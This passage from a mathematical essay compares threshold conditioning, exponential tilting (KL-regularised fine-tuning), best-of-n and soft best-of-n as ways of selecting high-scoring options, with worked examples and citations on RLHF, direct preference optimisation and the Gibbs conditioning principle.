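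Their opponents reply that these problems involve choosing a distribution, whereas a search chooses an individual option. A search for the highest score returns the top option every time. A conditional sampler can return a different passing option each time, and it does not raise the odds of a 10 relative to a 9 if both pass. It is also trivial to describe a procedure as a solution to some maximisation problem, since one can always invent an objective that gives 1 to whatever the procedure returns and 0 to everything else.

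Replacing the conditional distribution with its single most probable option can change the result completely. Suppose a language model can write 10³⁰ different natural essays that pass the threshold, each with probability 10⁻³¹, and one passing text that repeats the word "good" for a page, with probability 10⁻²⁰. A search for the most probable passing text finds the repetitive one. Conditioning returns it only about once in 10¹⁹ draws, because the natural essays have a combined probability of 0.1.

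The same number of bits can also take very different amounts of effort. The bit-flipping searcher in the previous section achieved a 100-bit result after scoring 101 strings, while rejection sampling would need about 10³⁰ draws. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns far more bits to the first.

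An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much search and conditioning can differ in practice. They used an algorithm that repeatedly changes the tokens of a text to raise its rating by a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The best text had a rating of 2.24, against 0.33 for the base model, Llama 2-chat. Its probability under the base model was only about exp(−1,340), and a conditional sampler would practically never produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and would raise the average rating by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues say that conditioning raises the average far more for the same divergence.

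The sceptics are therefore right that conditioning poorly describes a search that can reach any option. If a disastrous plan has a base probability of 10⁻¹², conditioning on the top 1% selects it with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰, while a search may select it every time. The difference shrinks as the threshold rises, and disappears when only the top-scoring option is left. Below that threshold, an argument about optimisers also applies to conditioning if it depends only on what high-scoring options are typically like, but not if it depends on finding one particular rare option.

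## Exponential tilting and KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Exponential tilting, unlike conditioning, has no threshold. It favours every higher-rated plan over every lower-rated one, by an amount that depends on the gap between their ratings. Its density ratio is

w = exp(βU)/M(β),

where M(β) is the moment generating function, the base average of exp(βU).

M(β) is the same for every option, so it cancels in the ratio of two options' probabilities. The tilt multiplies the odds of one option against another by exp(β × difference in score). At β = 1, a gap of 3 points multiplies the odds by about 20, whether the scores are 4 and 7 or 104 and 107. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. At β = 0, the tilt leaves the base distribution unchanged. If there are finitely many options, a very large β puts almost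 all the probability on the highest-scoring ones.

Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a softmax policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, describes how several fields, including control theory and language model training, arrived at this distribution independently.

### The optimum of a penalised objective

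Suppose an organisation can choose any distribution Q over plans, and wants a high expected score without moving far from the base distribution P. It could maximise

J(Q) = expected score under Q − (1/β) × KL(Q‖P).

The coefficient 1/β is the price of one nat of divergence, in points of score. A small β makes divergence expensive.

Dymetman finds the optimum using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Let P_β be the tilted distribution. The logarithm of its density ratio is log(P_β/P) = βU − log M(β), and solving for the score gives

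U = (1/β) log(P_β/P) + (1/β) log M(β).

Now average both sides under Q and subtract the penalty, which is 1/β times the average of log(Q/P) under Q. The terms in P cancel, and what remains is

J(Q) = (1/β) log M(β) − (1/β) KL(Q‖P_β).

The first term does not depend on Q. The second is zero when Q = P_β and lowers J for every other choice. The tilt is therefore the unique maximiser, and the maximum is (1/β) log M(β). Multiplying through by β gives the Gibbs variational formula, also named after Donsker and Varadhan:

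log M(β) = maximum over Q of [β × expected score under Q − KL(Q‖P)].

The proof covers only distributions Q with a finite expected score and a finite KL divergence from P. It also requires M(β) to be finite. If M(β) is infinite, J has no maximum. This happens at every β when scores are heavy-tailed.

We can check this with the two-plan example from the first section, where the routine plan has probability 0.9 and the ambitious one 0.1. Let their ratings be 0 and 1, and β = ln 9, or about 2.2. Then M(β) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and the density ratios are 1/1.8 = 0.56 and 9/1.8 = 5, which makes the two plans equally likely. The objective is 0.5 − 0.51/2.2 = 0.27, which matches ln(1.8)/2.2. It is lower for the base distribution (0.10) and for choosing the ambitious plan with certainty (−0.05).

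*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also finds the tilt with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that U − (1/β) log w has the same value for every option. If the values differed, moving a little probability from an option with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise J. In the example, both plans have the value 0.27.

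### What log M(β) determines

The function log M(β) determines the expected score and the KL divergence of every tilt. Its derivative is M′(β)/M(β). The numerator is the base average of U exp(βU), so the fraction is the base average of w × U, which is the expected score after tilting.

Averaging log w = βU − log M(β) under the tilted distribution gives the KL divergence:

KL = β × (expected score after tilting) − log M(β).

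Differentiating log M(β) a second time gives the variance of the score under the tilt, so the expected score rises with β as long as scores vary. Differentiating the KL formula shows that a small increase in the expected score adds β times as much to the KL divergence. At β = 2, for example, another 0.01 nats raises the expected score by about 0.005 points. The expected score therefore rises by 1/β points per additional nat, which matches the coefficient on the KL penalty. At the optimum, the gain in expected score from a small increase in KL divergence equals the increase in the penalty.

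The tilt is also the closest distribution to the base, in KL divergence, among those with the same expected score. If another distribution Q has the same expected score as P_β, its lower J must come from a larger penalty, so its KL divergence is higher. By the same reasoning, no distribution with the same KL divergence as the tilt has a higher expected score. If an organisation limits KL divergence instead of penalising it, the optimum is therefore still a tilt, provided that some tilt has a KL divergence exactly equal to the limit.

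### Normal and exponential scores

For a normal score with mean μ and standard deviation σ, log M(β) = βμ + β²σ²/2. The derivative is μ + βσ², so tilting raises the mean by βσ². Completing the square in the tilted density shows that the result is again normal, with the same standard deviation. The KL divergence is β(μ + βσ²) − log M(β) = β²σ²/2, and eliminating β gives

gain in expected score = σ√(2 × KL).

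Doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 3, the mean moves from 0 to 3 and the KL divergence is 4.5 nats. The probability of a score above 5 rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.023, a factor of about 79,000. Best-of-n needs at least about 79,000 draws to raise any probability by that factor. The density ratio of this tilt has no upper bound, because exp(βu) keeps growing with u.

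For an exponential score with rate 1, M(β) = 1/(1 − β) when β is below 1. The tilted density is proportional to exp(−(1 − β)u), so the tilted distribution is exponential with rate 1 − β and mean m = 1/(1 − β). The KL divergence is m − 1 − log m.

The table gives the expected score after tilting, with the KL divergence in brackets. The two base distributions have means of 0 and 1, and both have a variance of 1.

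| β | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 (0.005) | 1.11 (0.006) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (0.125) | 2 (0.31) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (0.41) | 10 (6.7) |
| 0.99 | 0.99 (0.49) | 100 (94) |
| 3 | 3 (4.5) | no tilt exists |

At β = 0.1, tilting raises the expected score by about the same amount for both distributions, at about the same KL divergence. The effect of a weak tilt depends mainly on the score's variance, so σ√(2 × KL) is a good approximation to the gain for any score that one can tilt. The results differ more as β approaches 1, where the exponential's expected score and KL divergence both grow without limit. At β = 1, the objective J for an exponential distribution with mean m is m − (m − 1 − log m) = 1 + log m, which increases with m and has no maximum. A small error in β also matters far more for the exponential. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies its expected score by 10 but adds only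 0.09 to the normal's.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers optimise the objective J when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of texts, then adjust the language model to raise the expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The reward is the proxy score here. Each prompt has its own distribution of responses and therefore its own M(β).

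Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why the KL penalty is necessary. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse, and cite studies of translation, summarisation and code generation in which maximising reward made outputs less fluent or less varied.

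The tilted distribution is the optimum of the objective, but training may not reach it. The network may be unable to represent it, and developers usually stop training while the objective is still improving. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the original.

There is some indirect evidence about how closely training follows the tilt. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic found that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and say that their own theory does not yet explain this. The normal formula above has exactly this form, so if rewards are roughly normal under the original model, a training run that passes through successively stronger tilts would produce the observed curve.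 Other paths could produce it too, so the match is suggestive at best.

Solving the tilt formula for the score gives U = (1/β) log w plus a constant for each prompt, so one can recover a reward from any fine-tuned model by comparing its probabilities with those of the original. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains how. The method assumes that the log-odds of a person preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. The constant cancels in that difference, so there is no need to calculate M(β), which would require a sum over every possible response.

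### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescales. Korbak and colleagues point out that the tilt has the same form, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(βU) as the likelihood. By the derivation above, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(Q‖P_β), the divergence of Q from the posterior P_β. This is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this equivalence to AI agents, where an option is an entire sequence of states instead of a single text.

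Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(U) is that probability, so the tilted model is the original model conditioned on its output being inoffensive. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 30% chance, tilting triples the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's. At β = 2 the ratio grows by a factor of nine, as if two independent judges both had to approve. Threshold conditioning fits the same scheme, with a likelihood of 1 for options that pass and 0 for the rest.

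The example requires that the reward is never positive, because exp(βU) must be at most 1 to be a probability. If scores have a maximum u_max, subtracting it from every score fixes this without changing the tilt. Drawing options from the base distribution and accepting each with probability exp(β(U − u_max)) then gives samples from the tilt. If scores have no upper limit, no constant is large enough to subtract. Normally distributed scores, for example, can be tilted at every β, but no event has a probability proportional to exp(βU), so the likelihood is only formal.

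On average, this accept-or-reject procedure accepts a fraction M(β)/exp(βu_max) of the draws, which is one in ten if scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 10. Liu and colleagues use it to generate training data. The true maximum reward of a language model's responses is unknown, so they estimate the acceptance probabilities from a sample of 64 responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that acceptance rates are often very low in high-dimensional problems. It also notes that many papers on language models call best-of-n "rejection sampling", though it is a different procedure.

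Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the KL penalty leads to collapse, and that a method that minimises a different divergence from the target, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as the usual one. This is good evidence that the penalty matters, but weaker evidence for treating the reward as a log-likelihood, because the two readings have the same optimum and no experiment on that optimum can separate them. The exponential needs a justification from outside the mathematics, such as the meaning of the reward in the example of inoffensive texts. Korbak and colleagues also say that their account gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

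### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n samples approximately from the tilt without requiring the maximum score. It draws n options from the base distribution and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βU). At β = 0 this is an ordinary draw, and as β grows it becomes best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) named the procedure, but *Q-Probe* (2024) had already used this kind of softmax sampling and proved that it converges to the tilt as n grows. Soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, divided by β, to each score and keeping the option with the highest total.

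The density ratio for an option with score u is

w = expected value of exp(βu) / (average of exp(β × score) over the batch),

where the batch consists of the option itself and n − 1 fresh draws. By the law of large numbers, the batch average approaches M(β) as n grows, and w approaches exp(βu)/M(β). Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove convergence whenever M(β) is finite. At any finite n, the option's own term is part of the batch average, so w can never exceed n. Soft best-of-n therefore keeps the cap of ordinary best-of-n, even where the tilt has none.

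Verdun and colleagues bound the speed of convergence for a finite set of options. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(β/2)/n.

Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 nats requires about 140 draws at β = 2, 3,700 at β = 5 and 550,000 at β = 10. The requirement grows roughly like exp(β) because, in the worst case, the tilt concentrates on options that are rare under the base distribution, and the batch has to contain some of them. Many score distributions need far fewer draws. The general bound is log(1 + c²/n), where c is the standard deviation of exp(βU) divided by its mean. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, c² is about 4 at β = 10, so 400 draws are enough. Verdun and colleagues also bound the shortfall in expected score, which is at most 8% for the same distribution with n = 100.

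Their further claim that the 1/n rate is the best possible in general appears to be wrong. For example, with two equally likely options scored 0 and 1, and β chosen so that exp(β) = 3, the tilt picks the better option with probability 0.75. Soft best-of-n picks it with probability 0.625 at n = 2, 0.694 at n = 4 and 0.724 at n = 8, so the error roughly halves each time n doubles. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.035, 0.0077 and 0.0017 nats, which fall at close to a 1/n² rate. At n = 8 the general bound is 0.031 nats, about 18 times the actual value. The upper bounds are still valid, so the numbers of draws above are sufficient but probably far more than necessary.

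Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study how far soft best-of-n moves from the base distribution. They assume that scores lie between 0 and some maximum R, and take the convergence result from Verdun and colleagues. Their own bound on the KL divergence from the base is

log( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−βR)) ).

The bound is zero at β = 0 and tends to log n as β grows. For fixed β, it tends to βR as n grows, however the scores are distributed, and can be far above the true divergence. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 10, the bound is 4.6 nats at n = 100 and tends to 10 nats as n grows, while the divergence of the tilt is 1.3 nats.

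Phan and colleagues prove a sharper result that does not require bounded scores. Soft best-of-n never has a larger KL divergence from the base than the tilt with the same β, as long as the tilt's divergence is finite. In the example, its divergence therefore stays below 1.3 nats at every n. They also give an upper bound on this divergence that can be estimated from the sampled scores alone. The bound is log n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities, averaged over batches. It exceeds the tilt's divergence by at most log 2, and in their simulations 16 batches were enough to estimate it reliably.

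### The size of score differences

Best-of-n and conditioning on a fixed top fraction use only the ranking of the scores, but the tilt also uses the size of the gaps. Suppose three equally likely plans have ratings of 1, 2 and 3. At β = 1, the tilt picks the top plan 67% of the time. If a reviewer raises that plan's rating from 3 to 10, the ranking doesn't change, so the other two rules behave as before, but the tilt now picks the plan 99.95% of the time. Exponentiating a normally distributed score also preserves the ranking, but the tilt, which was defined for every β, is then undefined for all positive β.

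Only linear rescalings, which shift the scores or change their units, preserve the family of tilts. A shift has no effect, and a change of units is equivalent to changing β. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only if the scale of the score is known, and the same value can be a weak tilt with one reward model and a strong tilt with another. The KL divergence can be interpreted without knowing that scale.

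Sensitivity to reward gaps is an advantage only if the gaps carry information. Liu and colleagues define the reward of a response as the log-odds that their reward model prefers it to a baseline response, so a gap of one point has a definite meaning. But the log-odds scale stretches probabilities near 1. Responses that beat the baseline with probability 99.9% and 99.99% differ by 2.3 points, and at their usual setting, equivalent to β = 2 here, the tilt multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 100. Distinguishing those two probabilities directly would take thousands of human comparisons, so the sizes of gaps at the top of the scale, where the tilt is most sensitive, depend mostly on how the reward model extrapolates.

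## The three models at an equal budget, and when they coincide

KL divergence applies to all three rules, so we can compare their expected scores at an equal budget. The budget here is 3.615 nats, the divergence of best-of-100 for continuous scores. Conditioning reaches this budget by keeping the top 2.69% of the base distribution, since log(1/0.0269) = 3.615. Tilting reaches it at β = 2.69 for a standard normal score and at β = 0.846 for an exponential score with rate 1.

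| Base distribution of the score | Tilting | Best-of-100 | Top 2.69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.69 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
| Exponential | 6.48 | 5.19 | 4.62 |
| Pareto, index 2 | no optimum | 17.7 | 12.2 |

Where the exponential tilt exists, it has the highest expected score of any distribution with the same KL divergence, so neither best-of-n nor conditioning can do better at an equal budget. Pareto-distributed scores have no exponential tilt, and distributions within the budget can have arbitrarily high expected scores. For exponentially distributed scores, reaching an expected score of 5.19 takes 2.54 nats of KL divergence with tilting, 3.62 with best-of-n and 4.19 with conditioning.

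Conditioning sometimes beats best-of-n. Suppose the score is almost exactly 1 for the top 2.69% of plans and almost exactly 0 for the rest, with tiny differences that prevent ties. Conditioning then scores 1, and a very strong tilt comes close to that, but best-of-100 scores only 0.935, because in 6.5% of runs none of its 100 draws is in the top group.

The three rules differ most in how often they produce extreme scores. A standard normal score exceeds 4 in about 0.003% of draws. At the common budget, this rises to 0.12% with conditioning, 0.32% with best-of-100 and 9.5% with tilting. The density ratio cannot exceed 37 for conditioning or 100 for best-of-100, but it is unbounded for tilting. Tilting also picks a plan from the lower half of the base distribution about once in 280 draws, while conditioning never does and best-of-100 almost never does.

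If a rule stays within the tilt's KL budget and nearly matches its expected score, the rule's distribution must be close to the tilt's. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if the rule's expected score falls short by ε, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most βε. When both use the whole budget, the divergence is exactly βε. The divergence is 0.49 nats for best-of-100 and 1.02 nats for conditioning when scores are normal, and 1.10 and 1.58 nats when scores are exponential.

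An equal KL budget does not guarantee equal side effects. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) warn that language models at the same KL divergence from the original model can behave very differently. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

### Every rule as conditioning on a random threshold

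Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch observe that best-of-n and the tilt, like most preference fine-tuning methods, multiply base probabilities by a nondecreasing function of the score. Any rule of this kind is equivalent to drawing a threshold at random and then conditioning on the score reaching it. The derivation below does not come from a published source, but it uses only a little calculus.

Let w(u) be the density ratio at score u, and let S(t) be the probability that a base draw scores at least t. As u increases, w(u) builds up from small increases. An increase of size w′(t)dt at the score t raises the density ratio of every option that scores at least t by the same amount. Conditioning on the threshold t has the same effect on a larger scale, since it gives each of those options a density ratio of 1/S(t). The increase therefore equals conditioning on t with weight S(t)w′(t)dt. Adding up all the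 increases gives the whole rule, so one can carry it out by drawing t with probability density

S(t) × w′(t)

and then drawing an option from the base distribution conditioned on a score of at least t. If w is above zero even at the lowest scores, the remaining probability goes to applying no threshold. The weights sum to 1 because w averages 1 under the base distribution.

For best-of-n, w = nF^(n−1), and the threshold has density n(n − 1)F(t)^(n−2) × (1 − F(t)) × f(t), where f is the base density of the score. This is the density of the second-highest of n scores. In other words, the runner-up sets the threshold, and the winner is an ordinary draw from the options above it. For the tilt, the threshold has density

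β exp(βt) × S(t) / M(β).

The numerator integrates to M(β) over all t, so the tilt has a proper threshold distribution only if M(β) is finite. Best-of-n avoids this problem because n draws always have a runner-up.

The exponential row of the table shows the effect of the random threshold. An exponential score that passes a threshold exceeds it by 1 on average, so the expected score is 1 plus the average threshold. Conditioning fixes the threshold at 3.62. In best-of-100, the threshold is the second-highest score, which averages 4.19. The tilt applies no threshold 15% of the time and otherwise draws one from an exponential distribution with mean 6.48, so its average threshold is 5.48, counting no threshold as zero. A random threshold can be higher on average than a fixed one for the same KL divergence because different thresholds can select the same option, and this overlap keeps the combined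 distribution closer to the base.

### Best-of-n as a tilt of the log-quantile

Best-of-n is exactly an exponential tilt of the log-quantile, log F(U), with strength n − 1. The moment generating function of log F(U) at that strength is the base average of F(U)^(n−1), which is 1/n, so dividing by it gives the factor n in the density ratio.

Results about exponential tilts therefore apply to best-of-n, with the log-quantile log F(U) as the score. For continuous scores, no distribution with the same KL divergence from the original distribution has a higher expected log-quantile than best-of-n. The log-quantile is never positive, so its moment generating function is finite at every positive tilt strength, whatever the tail of the original score.

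The two rules agree on the original score when it is a linear function of its own log-quantile. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for single draws with distinct scores this is the only case. Best-of-n, with n at least 2, equals a tilt with strength β if and only if there is an upper limit b such that

F(u) = exp( β(u − b)/(n − 1) ) for u up to b.

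This is a reflected exponential distribution, with density highest at b and decaying exponentially below it. Tilting and best-of-n coincide only if their density ratios, exp(βu) and F(u)^(n−1), are proportional, so F must be an exponential function of u up to b, where it reaches 1.

If the score is minus an exponential variable with rate 1, best-of-n is the tilt with β = n − 1 for every n. At n = 100 both have an expected score of −0.0100, while conditioning with the same budget gives −0.0136. None of the distributions in the table has this form. For large n, however, nearly all winners lie near the top of the range, so only the form there matters. Best-of-n and the tilt therefore almost agree when the score has an upper limit and a positive, finite density just below it, as a uniform score does.

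With discrete options, the agreement is only approximate. Balasundaram and Rameshwar take d equally likely options with scores proportional to log(i/d) for i = 1, ..., d. When n is at least 4, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the matching tilt is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or about 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

This result may help explain a numerical finding that Yang and colleagues call striking. They drew random base distributions and random rewards over more than 1,000 options, and for every n up to 1,000, best-of-n was within 0.01 nats of the tilt with the same KL budget. Their rewards are the logarithms of a second set of probabilities. If they generated those probabilities by rescaling uniform random numbers, the rewards are logarithms of uniform variables plus a constant, which is exactly the case the theorem covers. The experiment would then show little about reward models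 whose scores are distributed differently.

With few options, the rules can give very different results. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three options, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has an expected score of 0.42 and a KL divergence of 1.23 nats, while a tilt with the same divergence has an expected score of 0.53. Best-of-10 picks the middle option 54% of the time, although that option's score is much closer to the worst than to the best. The tilt depends on the gaps between scores, and it picks the middle option 13% of the time and the best one 62%. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum only when n is around 50, by which point it nearly always picks the best option.

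### The optimum for win rate

Another possible objective is the win rate, the probability that a selected option scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution. This equals the expected value of the selected option's quantile, F(U). Maximising it under a KL budget is the same problem as maximising expected score, with F(U) in place of U, so the optimum is an exponential tilt of the base distribution by F(U). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch derive this optimum and compare it with best-of-n, whose win rate is n/(n + 1).

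| n | KL budget (nats) | Best-of-n | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.67% | 67.59% |
| 10 | 1.403 | 90.91% | 90.95% |
| 100 | 3.615 | 99.01% | 99.01% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is below one percentage point. The optimum tilts by F(U) and best-of-n tilts by log F(U). Near the top of the distribution, where F is close to 1, log F is almost equal to F − 1. Subtracting 1 has no effect on a tilt, so the two rules become nearly identical as selection gets stronger.

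At the budget of best-of-100, conditioning has a win rate of 98.65%, which is close to that of best-of-100 itself. Tilting the original score gives the highest expected score but a lower win rate than either, at 97.1% for normal scores and 86.6% for exponential ones, because it uses more of its budget on a few very high scores.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch prefer win rate because human comparisons determine the reward only up to an increasing transformation. This is true if each comparison shows only which of two responses has the higher reward. But if the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in rewards, as direct preference optimisation assumes, enough comparisons also determine the gaps between rewards. Win rate is also a poor objective when those gaps matter. For example, a funder whose best grant could be worth a thousand ordinary ones would not want to count it as a single win.

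Khalaf and colleagues bring best-of-n even closer to the win-rate optimum with a procedure they call best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. Averaging n·q^(n−1) over this random n gives the density ratio

w = (μq + 1) × exp(μ(q − 1)),

where q is the option's quantile. Apart from the slowly changing factor μq + 1, this is an exponential tilt of q. They report that when the two have the same expected quantile, their KL divergences from the base differ by at most 0.007 nats. At μ = 3, for example, the formulas give 0.4946 nats for best-of-Poisson and 0.4939 for the tilt. The parameter μ is also continuous, so the procedure can select more weakly than best-of-2.

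"Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" describes best-of-Poisson as an approximation to KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which is correct for the uniform scores it assumes, or if the reinforcement learning uses quantiles as rewards, but not for rewards in general. The density ratio of best-of-Poisson never exceeds μ + 1, so it cannot reproduce the exponential tilt of a normal score, whose density ratio is unbounded.

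### Scores that are sums of many small parts

The rules also become similar, in a weaker sense, when an option has many parts and its score is the sum of the parts' scores. The simplest case is a sequence of coin flips scored by the number of heads.

Suppose we flip a fair coin 100 times and keep the sequence only if it has at least 70 heads. About one sequence in 25,000 passes. Of these, 59% have exactly 70 heads, and the average is 70.7, so each flip is heads with probability 0.707. Two particular flips are both heads with probability 0.497, compared with 0.499 if they were independent. A small sample of the flips is therefore hard to distinguish from independent flips of a coin that lands heads about 70% of the time.

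That biased coin is the exponential tilt of the fair one. With a score of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a tilt with β = log(7/3), or about 0.85, changes the odds of heads from 1:1 to 7:3. Tilting the whole sequence by its number of heads has the same effect as tilting each flip separately, because the exponential of the total score is a product with one factor per flip. The flips therefore remain independent.

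The general result is called the Gibbs conditioning principle. Csiszár proved a broad version in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). It concerns m independent parts with the same base distribution, conditioned on their average score being at least a, where a is above the base mean. As m grows, the distribution of any single part converges to the base distribution tilted so that its expected score is a. *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced* states informally that any fixed number of the parts behave like independent draws from that tilt.

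The example of a die shows why the limit is a tilt. Many different frequencies of the six faces give an average of at least 4.5. The probability that m rolls of a fair die show a particular set of frequencies is roughly exp(−m × KL), where KL is the divergence of those frequencies from the fair die's. As Balsubramani explains, frequencies whose divergence is δ nats above the smallest allowed are less likely by a factor of about exp(−mδ). For large m, nearly all the probability among rolls that average at least 4.5 therefore lies close to the frequencies with the smallest divergence. These are the frequencies of a tilt with an average of 4.5, under which a six comes up 35% of the time, a one 5%, and each face about 1.45 times as often as the next lower face.

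Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, gives a short proof that also bounds the error. The conditioned sequence has a total KL divergence of log(1/α) from the unconditioned one, where α is the probability that a sequence passes. In the coin example this is 10.15 nats, or 0.101 per flip. A single conditioned flip's divergence from a fair coin is at most this average. It is at least the sum of the 70% coin's divergence from a fair coin, which is 0.082, and the flip's divergence from the 70% coin. The flip's divergence from the 70% coin is therefore at most 0.019 nats, and its actual value is about 0.0001. As m grows, the average falls towards the tilt's divergence, so the bound goes to zero.

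This agreement holds for the parts of a sequence, but complete sequences can still differ. Every conditioned sequence has at least 70 heads, while 45% of sequences from the 70% coin have fewer. The total KL divergence of the conditioned sequences from the tilted ones is 1.36 nats for 100 flips and about 2.4 nats for 1,000 flips with a threshold of 700. It grows roughly as half the logarithm of m, but the divergence per flip tends to zero.

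### Best-of-n on long sequences

Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n. They model a text as m independent tokens and its reward as the sum of the tokens' rewards. With n = exp(mδ) candidate texts, the KL divergence per token of best-of-n from the tilt with a budget of mδ nats tends to zero as m grows. This is because a random text has a probability of about 1/n of scoring as high as the best of n, and by the Gibbs principle almost all texts that score that high have the token frequencies of a tilt.

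For any finite m, the tokens in a winning text are not independent, whereas under the tilt they are. In an example by Yang and colleagues with two-token texts and n = 2, the most valuable token appears in each position of the winning text with probability 0.334. If the tokens were independent, both would be the most valuable one with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078, because a text can often win with only one such token.

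The coin flips show how large the differences can be. The 70% coin has a divergence of 8.23 nats over 100 flips, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 3,745 sequences (exp(8.23)).

| Rule | KL (nats) | Expected heads | Below 70 heads | 80 heads or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on at least 70 | 10.15 | 70.7 | never | 0.0014% |
| Tilt to a 70% coin | 8.23 | 70.0 | 45% | 1.6% |
| Best of 3,745 | 7.19 | 67.8 | 86% | 0.0002% |

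Best-of-n has a lower KL divergence here than the formula gives, because many sequences tie.

Best-of-n and the tilt agree about typical long texts, but unusually high rewards are exponentially rarer under best-of-n. The last column is evidence of this, and the cap on best-of-n's density ratio proves it. At the tilt's typical reward, the tilt's density ratio is about exp(mδ), which equals n. At higher rewards, the tilt's ratio keeps growing exponentially with the excess over that typical reward, while best-of-n's ratio cannot exceed n. This disproves the conjecture by Yang and colleagues that unusually high or low rewards become rare at the same exponential rate under both rules.

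The theorem also requires an enormous n. At the same strength per flip, a sequence of 1,000 flips requires about 5 × 10³⁵ candidates. If n stays at 100 while the text gets longer, the divergence per token tends to zero simply because a fixed number of nats is divided by a growing m. The same is true even of the unselected base distribution. When many small, independent token rewards add up, the total is approximately normal, so with a fixed n the total gap between best-of-n and the tilt approaches the nonzero value in the normal row of the first table.

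Selecting each part separately requires far less sampling. If one flips the coin twice for each position and keeps a head whenever there is one, each position is heads with probability 0.75. This takes 200 flips, while best-of-3,745 takes 374,500 and averages fewer heads. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* likewise finds that best-of-n on whole blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer. Selecting part by part requires a separate score for each part, which a reward model that scores only finished texts does not provide.

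Real tokens are not independent, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The reward has to be a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent contexts. Schroeder (1993), *I-Projection and Conditional Limit Theorems for Discrete Parameter Markov Processes*, had already given a Markov version of Csiszár's principle. A language model with a finite context window fits the definition of a Markov sequence, but the theorem describes texts long enough for the frequencies of the possible contexts to settle down, and there are far too many possible contexts for any real text to be that long. The additive reward is restrictive too, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof however good the other steps are.

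Both language-model theorems also assume that the reward of each part is bounded. Yang and colleagues use a finite vocabulary in which every token has a probability above some fixed minimum under both the base model and the distribution that defines the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use a finite set of contexts, so there is a largest reward for any step. Under these assumptions, no single part can supply a large share of a high total, so selection has to shift the frequencies of all the parts a little. The Gibbs principle can hold without a strict bound, but a tilt with the required mean must exist. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) notes that if the parts' scores have no finite exponential moments, the excess may go to a single part while the others keep their base distribution.

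## Why exponential tilting breaks down when scores are heavy-tailed

The objective J, the expected score minus 1/β times the KL divergence, has no finite maximum when M(β) is infinite. For heavy-tailed scores, M(β) is infinite at every β above 0, so no distribution is optimal, however heavily the objective penalises divergence.

To see why, suppose an organisation considers only plans with scores up to a cutoff b. The best distribution is the tilt restricted to those plans, and by the derivation given earlier its value of J is

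(1/β) log M_b(β),

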